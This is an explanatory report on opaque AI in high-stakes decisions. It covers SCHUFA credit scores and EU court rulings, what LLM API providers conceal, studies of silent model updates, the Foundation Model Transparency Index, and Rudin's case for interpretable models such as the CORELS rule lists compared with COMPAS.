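# Black-box AI in high-stakes decisions: closed commercial systems, interpretable models and the use of opaque advice

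## What makes an AI system a black box

A black box is an AI model whose workings its user cannot follow, because the model is too complex, its owner keeps it secret, or both. A model here means a procedure that turns facts about a case into a prediction, such as the chance that a borrower will fail to repay. Developers usually fit it to records of past cases. Banks, courts, hospitals, employers and welfare offices use such predictions when they make decisions about people, and many buy them from a company instead of building a model themselves.

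Credit scoring is an old and well-documented example. The private German company SCHUFA sells banks, shops and phone companies a score for how reliably each person is likely to pay. It holds data on about 68 million people, nearly the country's whole adult population, according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026) by vzbv, Germany's federation of consumer organisations. In *Case C‑634/21* (2023), before the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), a lender had turned down a woman, identified as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held and asked it to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score (85.96%, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023)) and described its method in broad terms. It refused to disclose which items went into the calculation or how much each one counted, citing trade secrecy.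 It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, make the actual decisions.

OQ could not learn from either the lender or SCHUFA why she had received her score. The lender knew the score, but the German court that referred the case noted that a lender in this position does not have the information behind it. SCHUFA had that information but would not disclose it. OQ knew her own finances but could not tell which parts of them had counted against her.

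### Secrecy, complexity and lack of training

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin defines a black box as a function that is either proprietary or too complicated for any human to comprehend. Some models are both, but a model can easily be one without the other.

The formula behind SCHUFA's older credit scores was secret but probably fairly simple. In a privacy notice of December 2023, SCHUFA described logistic regression as its established method for credit scoring, though it reserved the right to use complex non-linear methods as well. Logistic regression multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Anyone who knew the weights could do this by hand, but the law let SCHUFA keep them secret. In January 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled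 against a woman whose car loan had at first fallen through because of incorrect information from SCHUFA. According to a summary of the ruling in *Weltverbrauchertag 2014* (2014), by the data protection commissioner of the state of Baden-Württemberg (Landesbeauftragter für den Datenschutz Baden-Württemberg), the company had to disclose which data it used but not the weights, because the legislature had meant to protect the score formula as a business secret. SCHUFA does, however, disclose its methods to the supervisory authority, according to its privacy notice.

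On 17 March 2026 SCHUFA introduced a score that anyone can recalculate. The lawyer Michael Huertas, in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*, reports that it uses 12 criteria where the previous model used about 250 data points. SCHUFA gives points for each criterion and adds them up to a score between 100 and 999, and the lender and the customer now see the same number. A person with no payment disruptions gets 264 points for that criterion. Someone who has settled one gets 100 points, rising to 135 after a year and 152 after two. About a quarter of the companies that bought the old scores had switched by March 2026, Huertas writes, and SCHUFA will keep both versions available until the end of 2028.

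A published large neural network is the opposite case. Anyone can download and run it, but nobody can tell from inspecting it why it gives the answers it does. Rudin points out that outsiders at least know what variables a complicated public model uses and can analyse its parts, whereas they may not even be able to try inputs on a simple secret model. COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict re-arrest, appears to be a simple secret model. Rudin also notes that a very simple secret model is easy to reverse-engineer, so a company that wants to keep its model secret has a reason to make it complicated.

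Jenna Burrell's 2016 article on opacity in machine learning also lists lack of technical training as a source of opacity. Most people cannot read code or a regression formula, so disclosure alone leaves the model as opaque to them as before. This problem reached the CJEU after an Austrian phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet. According to NYU's *Explaining Credit Scores*, the score the firm later showed her indicated excellent creditworthiness, so she may never have seen the score behind the refusal. In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court held that merely handing over an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. The customer must be able to understand which of her data the firm used, and how.

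Even a points table in plain language leaves some people dissatisfied. Between March and May 2026, German advice centres collected complaints about the new SCHUFA score, and vzbv found customers who could not work out why their rating had dropped. One had more than €300,000 in liquid funds, no debts, and a score of 695. Another asked, "What does my flat have to do with my finances?" vzbv warns that these selected case reports cannot show how common such problems are. Some also concern the criteria themselves rather than opacity in the sense used here. The customer who asked about the flat understood that housing history counts but disputed that it should. A readable model shows how the score was calculated. That does not make the criteria sensible, but people can only argue about the criteria once they know what they are.

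### Why having the weights is not enough

Weights are the learned numbers that determine what a neural network computes. A person can have all of a network's weights and still not understand the network, as an example small enough to work through by hand shows.

Suppose a lender knows two things about each applicant: *m*, the number of missed payments in the past year, and *n*, the number of new loan applications elsewhere in the past month. One possible model is a rule with two conditions:

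IF *m* is at least 1 AND *n* is at least 1, THEN refuse; otherwise grant.

A neural network can do the same job. It consists of units, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. The function here replaces any negative sum with zero. Three units receive the two facts:

A = max(0, 2*m* − *n*)

B = max(0, 2*n* − *m*)

C = max(0, *m* + *n*)

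A last unit computes the score, 2C − A − B, and the lender refuses if the score is above 1.

| Missed payments (*m*) | New applications (*n*) | A | B | C | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | grant |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | grant |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | refuse |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | refuse |

The network and the rule agree on every possible applicant, because the score is 0 if either count is zero and at least 2 otherwise. This is not obvious from the nine weights and takes some algebra to work out. Unit A grows with missed payments, and its output counts in the applicant's favour, so a reader who looked only at that unit would wrongly conclude that the network rewards people for missing payments. No single unit represents "both conditions hold" either. That information depends on whether the three outputs cancel when combined.

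The network is hard to read because it replaces negative sums with zero. Otherwise, the score would always be 2(*m* + *n*) − (2*m* − *n*) − (2*n* − *m*), which simplifies to *m* + *n*, a points table with one point per item. Because of the replacement, different formulas apply to different people. The score is *m* + *n* while A and B are both above zero, 3*n* once B drops to zero, and 3*m* once A does. Every unit that can switch on or off can double the number of on/off combinations, so three units allow at most eight, and 300 allow up to 2³⁰⁰, a 91-digit number. A real network will not reach all of these combinations, but there are still too many for anyone to go through one by one.

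Real networks are also deep, with many layers of units. Units in the second layer receive mixtures like A and B instead of missed payments, and units in the tenth receive mixtures of mixtures. No engineer assigns meanings to these units. Training gradually adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and a network can have a very low error while one unit responds to several unrelated things and one idea is spread over thousands of units. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, list disentangling the concepts inside neural networks among their field's main unsolved problems, and researchers who study the internals of networks have made only partial progress since.

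Large networks are also hard to understand because they have so many weights. The largest published language models have hundreds of billions or more, and reading 100 billion of them at one per second would take about 3,200 years. Someone who has the weights can reproduce any output exactly and trace every multiplication that led to it. But they lack an account of the computation that is short enough to keep in mind and lets them predict what the network will do with the next case. The two-condition rule is such an account of the toy network. For a large network, there may be no short account that is also accurate.

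### Interpretable models and explanations added afterwards

An interpretable model is one that its makers build in a form people can read directly, so that its explanation is the model itself. What counts as readable depends on the field. Rudin and colleagues describe the usual recipe as a search for the model with the lowest value of

average error + C × interpretability penalty,

where the penalty might be the number of rules and C sets how much accuracy the developer would give up for a simpler model. If each rule costs 0.01, a further rule gets in only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. Readability also comes in degrees, from a short list of rules that a person can take in whole to a large model with a few constraints on its form.

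This works most naturally for tabular data (records in rows and named columns, such as age, income and prior arrests) because each column means something on its own. People would learn nothing from a rule about five pixels of an X-ray, because a single pixel has no meaning by itself.

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a black box's output that a separate method produces afterwards. Its faithfulness is how closely it matches what the model computed. Rudin stresses that an explanation can agree with the model's outputs without being faithful, because a second model can give the same answers from different facts. Suppose the toy lender's past applicants with both a missed payment and a new application all happened to be tenants, and everyone else owned a home. The explanation "the network refuses tenants" would match every past decision, but it would be false because the network receives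 no information about housing.

### Measuring and inspecting a model

People who cannot read a model can still measure how well it predicts, and two measures recur in this literature, AUC and calibration. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose a model gives risks of 80% and 40% to two people who later defaulted, and 50%, 20% and 10% to three who repaid. The defaulter has the higher risk in five of the six possible pairs of a defaulter and a repayer, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A model is well calibrated if its percentages match how often the outcome occurs, so that about 30% of cases given a 30% risk turn out positive. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If the developer halved all five risks, the ranking and the AUC would stay the same, but risks that had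 been well calibrated would now be too low. This would not matter to a lender who only wants to reject the riskiest tenth of applicants, but it would matter to one who sets interest rates by the percentage.

How far outsiders can go beyond such measurements depends on their access. With black-box access, a person can only query the model, often through an API, an interface that lets customers send inputs to a model on the company's computers and get outputs back. With white-box access, a person can examine the model's internals, including its weights. Outside-the-box access covers documents, data and code about how the developer made the model and how people use it. The terms can be confusing, because a large network is still a black box to an auditor with white-box access, in the sense that it is too complex to understand. A lender that buys credit scores has less than ordinary black-box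 access. It gets one number per customer and cannot vary the inputs to see what changes, because the scoring company takes them from its own records.

### High stakes and the main positions

Even Rudin and colleagues, who are among the strongest advocates of interpretable models, say that interpretability is probably unnecessary when a model picks advertisements, or when a person can check or correct the result afterwards, as when software outlines the chambers of the heart on a scan. In this report, a decision is high-stakes when its effects are serious and hard to reverse and it falls on someone who did not choose the model. Detention before trial is a clear example, because nobody can give back the weeks in jail. The stakes depend on how a model is used, since the same credit score may be used to decide on a €10 phone contract one day and a mortgage the next.

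People disagree about whether black boxes belong in high-stakes decisions. Rudin wants developers to use interpretable models instead, and thinks this would sacrifice little or no accuracy in most high-stakes applications. Others would judge a model by its tested performance, whether or not anyone can understand how it works. Many researchers and regulators accept black boxes but want explanations of their outputs, or audits by outsiders. Another group puts the person affected first, and holds that this person is owed reasons even if the model is accurate on average. Companies that sell models, and some courts and legislatures, hold that part of a model may legitimately stay secret, to protect the investment in it or to keep people from gaming the result.

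## What AI companies keep hidden behind their APIs, and why

Companies that sell large language models through an API usually keep the weights secret. Customers could not read the weights even if they had them, but companies also hide much that customers could understand, including many of the written instructions and filters that shape the answer, and often the version of the model in use.

### The path of a request

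Suppose a lender sends a model a summary of a loan application and asks whether an employee should review it, yes or no. The lender knows the text it sent and chooses the endpoint, an address where a provider serves a named model.

The provider may add its own written instructions, called a system prompt, to the lender's text. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) compares what nine model developers and seven hosting companies disclose, but leaves out the content of system prompts because outsiders cannot inspect the ones in use. A new prompt can change a product overnight. In 2025, altered system prompts reached users of Grok, xAI's chatbot on X, three times. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the third, according to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025).

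Next, the provider routes the request to a particular version of the model. The name the lender asked for may be an alias that refers to different versions over time. Anthropic tells customers that its aliases "update over time", and Google's alias for a Gemini model always points to the latest stable version. DeepSeek made ten documented releases under the name deepseek-chat over nineteen months. Abraham and Bucknall found that all nine developers offer dated or numbered version names, but only five document a name that a customer can pin, and only two publish a list of which version each alias currently stands for. The response may include a version name, but the lender has to trust the provider that it is correct.

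The host may also have compressed the model by storing each weight with fewer digits, which makes it cheaper to run but can change its answers. Of the seven hosts, only Together AI stated what precision it used.

The model then gives a score to every token in its vocabulary, a token being a word or a piece of one. Software converts the scores into probabilities and draws the next token at random from them. Customers can often set the temperature, *T*, which controls how random the draw is. If *z* stands for a token's score, then

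probability of token *i* = exp(*zᵢ*/*T*) ÷ the sum of exp(*zⱼ*/*T*) over all tokens *j*.

If "yes" scores 2, "no" scores 1 and no other token matters, the lender gets a "yes" 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at 0.5. Near zero, it almost always gets "yes". Even then, the scores vary slightly between requests because providers process them in batches and on different machines, so an application whose two scores are nearly equal can get "yes" on one request and "no" on another.

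The lender might like to know whether the model's "yes" had a probability of 51% or 99%, though this would show how likely the model was to choose that word, not the applicant's risk. Most providers do not return the figure. Chauvin and colleagues sent a request to all 813 endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers. Of the 710 that responded, 164 (23%) returned token probabilities on request, and only for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens.

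Many models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and a provider can withhold this trace. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) report that two endpoints on Amazon's Bedrock service hid it for OpenAI's gpt-oss models. OpenAI has published the weights of those models, so people who run them on their own machines can read the traces.

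Finally, filters may check the request, the answer or both. Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter to OpenAI's models by default, which OpenAI's own API does not, so the same model can respond differently depending on who sells it. If a filter stops the loan summary, the lender may learn that something went wrong but not which rule the summary broke. The lender never receives the weights or the training data.

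### What companies publish about their models

Customers can also read what a developer publishes. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures how much developers disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average was just over 40, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Seven companies in the middle, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, averaged 36.

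The drop from 58 to 40 probably overstates the decline, because the team replaced some indicators and made others harder to satisfy. It also scored four companies for the first time, and all four scored in the bottom half. Of the nine companies in both editions, seven scored lower and two scored higher, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Some of the decline is real, though. AI21 Labs disclosed its computing power, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta, which fell from 60 to 31, released no technical report for its Llama 4 model, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%.

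The industry was most opaque about its training data, its training compute, how people use the models, and how that use affects society. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, scored zero for disclosing basic information about their models, such as size and architecture. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests whose results it reported. A hospital therefore cannot tell from a vendor's medical exam score whether the model had seen the questions before.

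A company can publish its model's weights and still keep other information hidden. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all release weights, and they scored 32, 31 and 26.

### Silent updates

Companies earn credit in the Index for what they disclose about their flagship models. Customers also need to know whether the model they are using is still the one the company described. A silent update is an unannounced change to a served model or its settings.

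Chauvin and colleagues looked for such changes by sending the letter "x" every hour for more than four months to 189 endpoints from 10 providers. They asked for one token in reply, along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. The reply itself does not matter, because retraining or compressing a model typically alters all its weights, which shifts the probabilities after almost any prompt, including "x".

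The log probabilities vary even when the model stays the same, so a difference between two readings does not prove that the model has changed. The researchers averaged each token's log probability over 24 hourly readings, did the same for the next 24, and took the average absolute difference across tokens. Suppose two tokens average −0.5 and −1.5 on one day and −2.0 and −0.3 on the next. The differences are 1.5 and 1.2, which average 1.35. The researchers flagged a change only if this figure was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint, to avoid false alarms from endpoints whose readings normally vary a lot. In tests on open models that they had altered by known amounts, the underlying comparison could detect a single step of further training. Hourly monitoring costs about 14 cents a year per endpoint at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices.

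They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints:

| Provider | Endpoints | Suspected changes | Changes per endpoint per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 14 | 9 | 2.2 |
| Lambda | 18 | 6 | 1.9 |
| Azure | 4 | 2 | 1.3 |
| Crusoe | 4 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Nebius | 36 | 7 | 0.9 |
| Chutes | 71 | 11 | 0.8 |
| xAI | 14 | 1 | 0.4 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0 | 0 |
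| All | 189 | 37 | 0.86 |

Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. This is partly because the seven providers that mainly serve such models ran 152 of the 189 endpoints. But these providers also had a higher rate of changes, about 1.1 per endpoint per year, against 0.3 for Azure, xAI and OpenAI together. Customers who choose an open model to avoid unexpected changes get that benefit only if they run it in-house.

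No provider confirmed any of the changes. When the researchers wrote to some of them about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius would not share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply. The test cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware, and one change at Chutes was probably a cosmetic difference in how the software turned tokens into text. The test also works only on endpoints that return probabilities.

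The 2026 follow-up by Chauvin and colleagues uses only the returned text. The method looks for prompts on which two tokens are tied as the most likely output, so that an endpoint set to zero temperature sometimes returns one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the weights tends to break the tie, and one of the two answers disappears. Daily checks of 53 endpoints over 23 days found eight lasting changes. One matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog, which recorded that on 29 January the company had redirected requests for a 7-billion-weight Mistral model to a different model twice the size. Customers who missed the entry would have kept requesting the old model by name and getting answers from the new one.

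Abraham and Bucknall examined nine developers' documents to see whether an outsider could link the model behind an API to the one in the developer's published safety tests. Seven of the nine publish safety figures, but none provides a way to make the link. For example, OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while the API offers dated versions such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. The report does not specify which of these OpenAI tested. Anthropic came closest, because it names a fixed version and states that it tested the final release, but customers still cannot check that this is the version they receive. Eight of the nine keep public release notes, but only two of those eight flag changes that matter for safety. One researcher did the scoring and the other checked the evidence, so some individual scores are debatable. The finding that no developer provides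 a way to make the link is more reliable, because they searched specifically for counterexamples.

The model-hosting service Replicate shows that such a link is technically possible. It labels each model with a hash, a code computed from the model's contents that changes if they change. Someone who records the hash during a test can later check whether the model has changed.

### What an update does to a validated model

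A hospital that validated a model last month tested one combination of weights, instructions and filters. If the provider has since changed any of these, the hospital's results describe a system it no longer uses. If changes come at random, an endpoint has about a 7% chance of changing within a month and a 58% chance within a year at the average rate in the table. At Fireworks's rate, the chance within a month is 17%.

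An update can do harm even when it reduces the total number of errors. Suppose the old version made errors in 80 of 1,000 test notes and the new one makes errors in 60. The update may have corrected 50 errors and introduced 30 new ones, and those 30 may all concern children's doses, where staff had learned to trust the system. Updates can also affect which cases people check. If a lender reviews every application with a risk score above 70 and an update lowers all scores by five points, applications that used to score 71 to 75 will no longer be reviewed.

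Providers do not always notice such problems. In 2025, infrastructure faults at Anthropic degraded answers from its Claude models for weeks before anyone detected them, and at the peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) report a smaller case from their trial of 25 programming prompts, in which Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed every test one day and failed one the next. They suspect a silent change, but the model's answers also varied between repeated runs, so the failure could be chance. They also cite a well-known finding that the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. They describe this as a change without a new version, but Chauvin and colleagues point out that the study compared openly different versions. The drop therefore shows how much an update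 can change a model's output, but it is not evidence that OpenAI hid an update.

Chishti and colleagues advise customers to write down what the model must do, test each area of risk separately and refuse any update that fails. A customer can refuse only if the provider keeps the old version available under a fixed name. Otherwise the customer can test the update only after it has taken effect, and can then only adapt or switch to something else.

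### The companies' case for secrecy

Developing a good model takes a lot of money and many failed attempts, but copying the finished file costs almost nothing. If the law made a credit bureau publish its formula, or an AI company its weights, a competitor could sell the same product without paying for the failed attempts. Fewer firms would then invest, and the public would get worse models. A mistaken disclosure is also permanent, because nobody can recall a file that others have downloaded.

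Competitors can copy much of what a model does even without its weights. In distillation, a developer collects a stronger model's answers to many prompts and trains its own model on them. Token probabilities and full reasoning traces contain far more information than the answer alone, so withholding them makes distillation slower and more expensive. Outputs can also reveal a model's design. Chauvin and colleagues note that researchers have used token probabilities to work out the width of a commercial model's internal layers and to extract part of the model itself. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI all have contracts that restrict the use of their services to build competing products. These contracts offer some protection, but they are hard to enforce against someone who conceals their activity by using many accounts or who lives in another country.

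Secrecy can also limit misuse. Someone with a model's weights can train away its refusals, and someone who knows exactly what a filter detects can word a request to avoid it. When a provider changes a model because people have found a way past its safeguards, a detailed notice of the fix would show attackers the weakness, which other companies' models may still have.

Training data and usage logs also contain facts about real people, so a lender cannot publish the loan files it used to build a score, and a hospital cannot publish its patients' notes. Token probabilities are also a privacy risk, because researchers have used them to reconstruct a prompt from the output.

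The last argument applies mostly to systems that score people. If a tax authority published what triggers an audit, evaders would know what to avoid. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) cites a study of Uber drivers who organised online to exploit the company's system for managing them, while Uber kept changing it to close the loopholes. Gaming also hurts honest loan applicants, because a score that anyone can inflate stops being useful and the lender has to use something cruder.

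### Why the companies should not be the judges

Cofone and Strandburg, who are law professors, accept that some of these risks are real but object that companies now decide for themselves how much secrecy the risks justify. A company that discloses may face lawsuits, embarrassment and tougher competition, while most of the benefits go to other people. Companies will therefore cite trade secrets and gaming to justify secrecy whether their models are excellent or poor. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which one party acts on behalf of another that cannot watch it closely. Cofone and Strandburg count private lenders and employers as agents of the public in this sense because the law gives them public duties, such as the duty not to discriminate.

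The main example is an experimental hiring tool that Amazon trained on past hiring decisions. The tool put women at a disadvantage. Amazon discovered this in its own tests, but a rejected applicant could hardly have discovered it.

They also think that gaming is rarer than companies suggest. It requires a criterion that only loosely tracks what the decision-maker wants to know, and that people can easily meet without becoming better candidates. Applicants could game a charity's rule of hiring anyone with ten hours of volunteering, but hardly anyone would fake ten hours a week over five years. Similarly, someone who pays every bill on time to keep the 264 points in SCHUFA's published table has become the customer that lenders are looking for. There are exceptions, such as when police identify gang members by who visits a secret hideout. That criterion is accurate, but it becomes useless as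 soon as the gang finds out and moves.

Cofone and Strandburg point out that trade secret law normally lets competitors take a product apart or invent the same thing independently, which limits how long a secret lasts. Neither works well against a scoring system, because each person sees only their own result and often only the owner has the records needed to build a rival. The secret can then last much longer than it takes to recover the investment. If a government agency has commissioned a custom model, it has already paid for the development through the contract.

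One proposal is for companies to disclose the error profile first, because it carries the least risk. The error profile is the rate at which a system wrongly refuses people and wrongly accepts them, overall and for each group. A system that is wrong in 10% of cases overall may be wrong about 3% of one group and 35% of another. Nobody can rebuild or game a model from a few such percentages. If the pattern looks bad, the company would have to explain it, or disclose more if it has no good explanation. Regulators, courts or auditors could see details that applicants and competitors do not.

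Uneven error rates can have an innocent explanation, however. Suppose a credit score sorts people into a 20% and a 60% risk of default, these risks are accurate for both group A and group B, and the lender refuses everyone at 60%. If half of group A and a quarter of group B are in the risky category, the lender refuses a third of the people in group A who would have repaid, but only a seventh of those in group B. Cofone and Strandburg would let the lender make this argument, since they treat disparities as creating a presumption that the company can rebut. But they also call such disparities highly suggestive of self-serving design, which is too strong a claim when the groups have different default rates.

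The errors can also be hard to measure. A lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. The authors reply that an estimate is enough, and that a company without one should not use the system. This is reasonable for a credit score, but a general-purpose language model makes different errors in every task, so the lender or hospital would have to measure the errors in its own tasks, and do so again after each update.

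### Disclosure to an auditor alone

If an independent auditor could examine the weights, training data, system prompts and update history but had to keep the details confidential, the argument that disclosure helps applicants game the system would lose nearly all its force, because applicants would learn nothing they could use. The argument about distillation would weaken just as much, because an auditor needs far fewer outputs than someone copying the model and has no product to train. The company already takes a greater risk of distillation by selling outputs in bulk to customers it barely knows.

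If companies disclosed only to a limited audience, such as auditors, the concerns about investment and misuse would be reduced to the risk of a leak. That risk is serious for the weights of a leading model, since one careless or bribed employee could leak them. This is a good reason not to send auditors a copy, but they could still examine the model on the company's own machines. Some firms already make limited disclosures. SCHUFA discloses to its supervisory authority, and IBM gives outside bodies such as auditors access to its training data.

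Privacy is the strongest reason for withholding data even from an auditor bound by confidentiality, because the auditor is still another stranger reading patients' notes. For many questions, though, the auditor needs only statistics, such as how many of the patients were children.

Auditors may go easy on a company that pays them, and few people understand both machine learning and the field being audited, such as consumer credit. Even after a confidential audit, someone in OQ's position would still not know why she got her score.

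An audit also goes out of date when the model changes, so customers need to know when it does. None of the five arguments gives a company much reason to hide this. A version code and a date reveal nothing about the weights, the training data or anyone's personal details, and very little to an attacker about a repaired safeguard. Providers could fairly object that they adjust their systems constantly and that a complete log would bury the changes that matter. Abraham and Bucknall suggest sorting changes by their effect. A provider would test the model again if its abilities or refusals had shifted substantially, and update the documentation if its behaviour had drifted measurably. For a change to a component such as a filter or a system prompt, disclosure would be enough.

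## The case for interpretable models in high-stakes decisions

Audits and change logs make a black box easier to supervise, but they leave it in use. In a 2019 paper, Rudin argues that most high-stakes decisions should not depend on one at all. She says that an interpretable model can usually predict just as well, that people find its mistakes more easily, and that it goes wrong less often in daily use. She thinks black boxes spread anyway because companies can charge for them while other people bear the consequences of the mistakes.

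### Accuracy and hidden errors

Rudin calls it a myth that accurate models for tabular data must be complicated. When the data are well prepared, neural networks and large collections of decision trees often do no better than logistic regression or a short list of rules. Rudin accepts that some high-stakes tasks may need a black box, but reports finding no such task in years of work on healthcare, criminal justice, power grids and credit.

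A readable model can even end up more accurate, because people who understand it can improve the data. Rudin's team had to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York from dispatchers' typed notes and cable records dating back to the nineteenth century. Rudin (2025) recalls in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that none of the complex methods the team tried beat logistic regression. The power engineers could follow the regression model, and their comments helped the team correct the dataset and refine the problem. These changes improved the predictions far more than switching algorithms, which had made a difference of at most 1%.

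Rudin argues that an interpretable model can use any pattern strong enough to improve a black box's predictions, provided that the analyst chooses a form flexible enough to express it. She is responding to some developers' claim that black boxes find subtle patterns nobody would think to look for.

One neural network for reading X-rays had a hidden error. Its developers noticed that it was using the word "portable", which was printed on some images to describe the X-ray machine. Hospitals use portable machines for patients who are too ill to move, so the word can help predict illness in one hospital but mislead in another. Rudin says that nobody could have overlooked this in an interpretable model, but that a post-hoc explanation would also have revealed it. The example is a good reason to look inside a model, but it favours interpretable models over post-hoc explanations only if those explanations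 are often unfaithful, as Rudin also claims.

### COMPAS and a list of three rules

COMPAS is Rudin's main example. Its owner, Northpointe (now Equivant), uses a questionnaire to collect 137 facts about a defendant. Many concern the criminal record, but others include how often the defendant has moved in the past year and whether a parent ever went to prison. Northpointe combines the answers into subscales, such as history of violence, then calculates a weighted sum of the subscales and the defendant's ages at the first and current offences. Courts receive a score from 1 to 10. Northpointe has published this outline, but not the weights or how it calculates the subscales. Rudin says COMPAS would be an interpretable model if the company published the rest.

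Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, wanted to know whether a readable model could do the same job. They wrote a program called CORELS that searches for the best short list of rules, and ran it on data about defendants in Broward County, Florida, where COMPAS was in use. The news organisation ProPublica had published the data as part of an investigation of the score. One of the resulting lists is:

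IF the defendant is 18 to 20 years old and male, THEN predict an arrest within two years;

ELSE IF the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, THEN predict an arrest;

ELSE IF the defendant has more than three prior offences, THEN predict an arrest;

ELSE predict no arrest.

The first rule that fits determines the prediction. Suppose Daniel is a 19-year-old man with no prior offences, and Maria is a 45-year-old woman with three. The first rule fits Daniel, so the list predicts an arrest. Maria is too old for the first two rules and has one offence too few for the third, so the list predicts no arrest. Either of them could check this in seconds. If a clerk had entered four offences for Maria by mistake, the list would predict an arrest, and her lawyer could see which number to challenge.

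Angelino and colleagues treated a COMPAS score of 5 or more as a prediction that the defendant would reoffend within two years. In each of ten rounds, they trained CORELS on nine tenths of the data and tested both models on the remaining tenth. On average, COMPAS was right about 66.0% of defendants, and the CORELS lists, which used only age, sex and prior offences, were right about 66.5%. The results varied by almost two percentage points from round to round, so the two models were about equally accurate. They also made similar errors. Among defendants who did not reoffend, both wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than white ones. The researchers suggest that this is because the Black defendants in the data tended to be younger and had more crimes on record, an average of 4.4 compared with 2.6 for white defendants.

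The test favoured the lists in two ways. CORELS learned from people in the same county whose outcomes were already known, whereas COMPAS had scored the defendants in advance. This matters little in practice, since any county with good records could train a model the same way. The more serious advantage is that reducing COMPAS to yes or no discards the difference between a 5 and a 10, which could be useful to a judge. The lists have no comparable scale, but other interpretable models can provide graded risks. Rudin's example is a five-item points table for predicting arrests, which another program produced from data. Both COMPAS and the lists were wrong for about a third of the defendants, so a judge should not put much trust in either.

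The list also shows that Daniel's sex counted against him. A 19-year-old woman with no prior offences would get the opposite prediction. Many people would call it unfair to detain a man when a woman with the same record goes free. Others would reply that if young men really do reoffend more often, a model that ignores sex exaggerates the risk that young women pose. People can have this argument because the list is readable, and they can also find out what it would cost to drop the criterion. When the researchers let CORELS use only age and prior offences, it found an even shorter list of comparable accuracy:

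IF the defendant has more than three prior offences, THEN predict an arrest;

ELSE IF the defendant is under 25 and has two or three prior offences, THEN predict an arrest;

ELSE predict no arrest.

Under this list, Daniel gets a prediction of no arrest.

### Mistakes in use

When a formula is secret, even its owner's description of it can be wrong without anyone noticing. According to Northpointe's documentation, the COMPAS score falls by a fixed amount for each year of age. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tested this on the Broward County data. They reasoned that people with no earlier arrests or other known risk factors should have the lowest possible score for their age. If the documentation were correct, these lowest scores would fall at a constant rate with age. Instead, the underlying score fell by about 0.056 points a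 year up to age 33, 0.032 from then until 50, and 0.021 after that. The result is a conjecture, because they lacked the answers to many of the COMPAS questions and only the company can check the formula. They also found defendants with long criminal records and low scores, but could not tell whether these were mistakes.

Data entry is another source of mistakes. Suppose clerks get 1% of the inputs wrong, and the errors are independent. The chance that all 130 inputs to a score are correct is 0.99¹³⁰, or about 27%. About 73% of defendants would therefore have at least one error in their data, compared with about 3% if the score used only three inputs.

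These percentages overstate the advantage of short models, because most errors on a long questionnaire barely affect the score, whereas a wrong number of prior offences can reverse the prediction of a three-rule list. The stronger argument is that people can find and correct errors in a short model. Rudin and colleagues cite documented cases in which errors in people's criminal histories produced wrong COMPAS scores that they had no way to correct after the decision. Publication alone does not prevent such errors. Angelino and colleagues report that officials have miscalculated the Arnold Foundation's public-safety assessment in serious criminal cases, although it has only nine factors and is fully public.

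Rudin objects to secret and needlessly complicated risk scores, not to all risk scores. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020), which she co-wrote, notes that risk scores have helped some jurisdictions reduce costs, racial disparities or the number of people in jail.

### Who profits and who pays

Rudin argues that courts pay for COMPAS, even if a three-rule list predicts as well, partly because nobody can make money from the list. A company can charge for every prediction from a secret model, but once the rules are public, anyone can apply them for free. Companies therefore have little reason to look for simple models, and good reason not to publish any they find.

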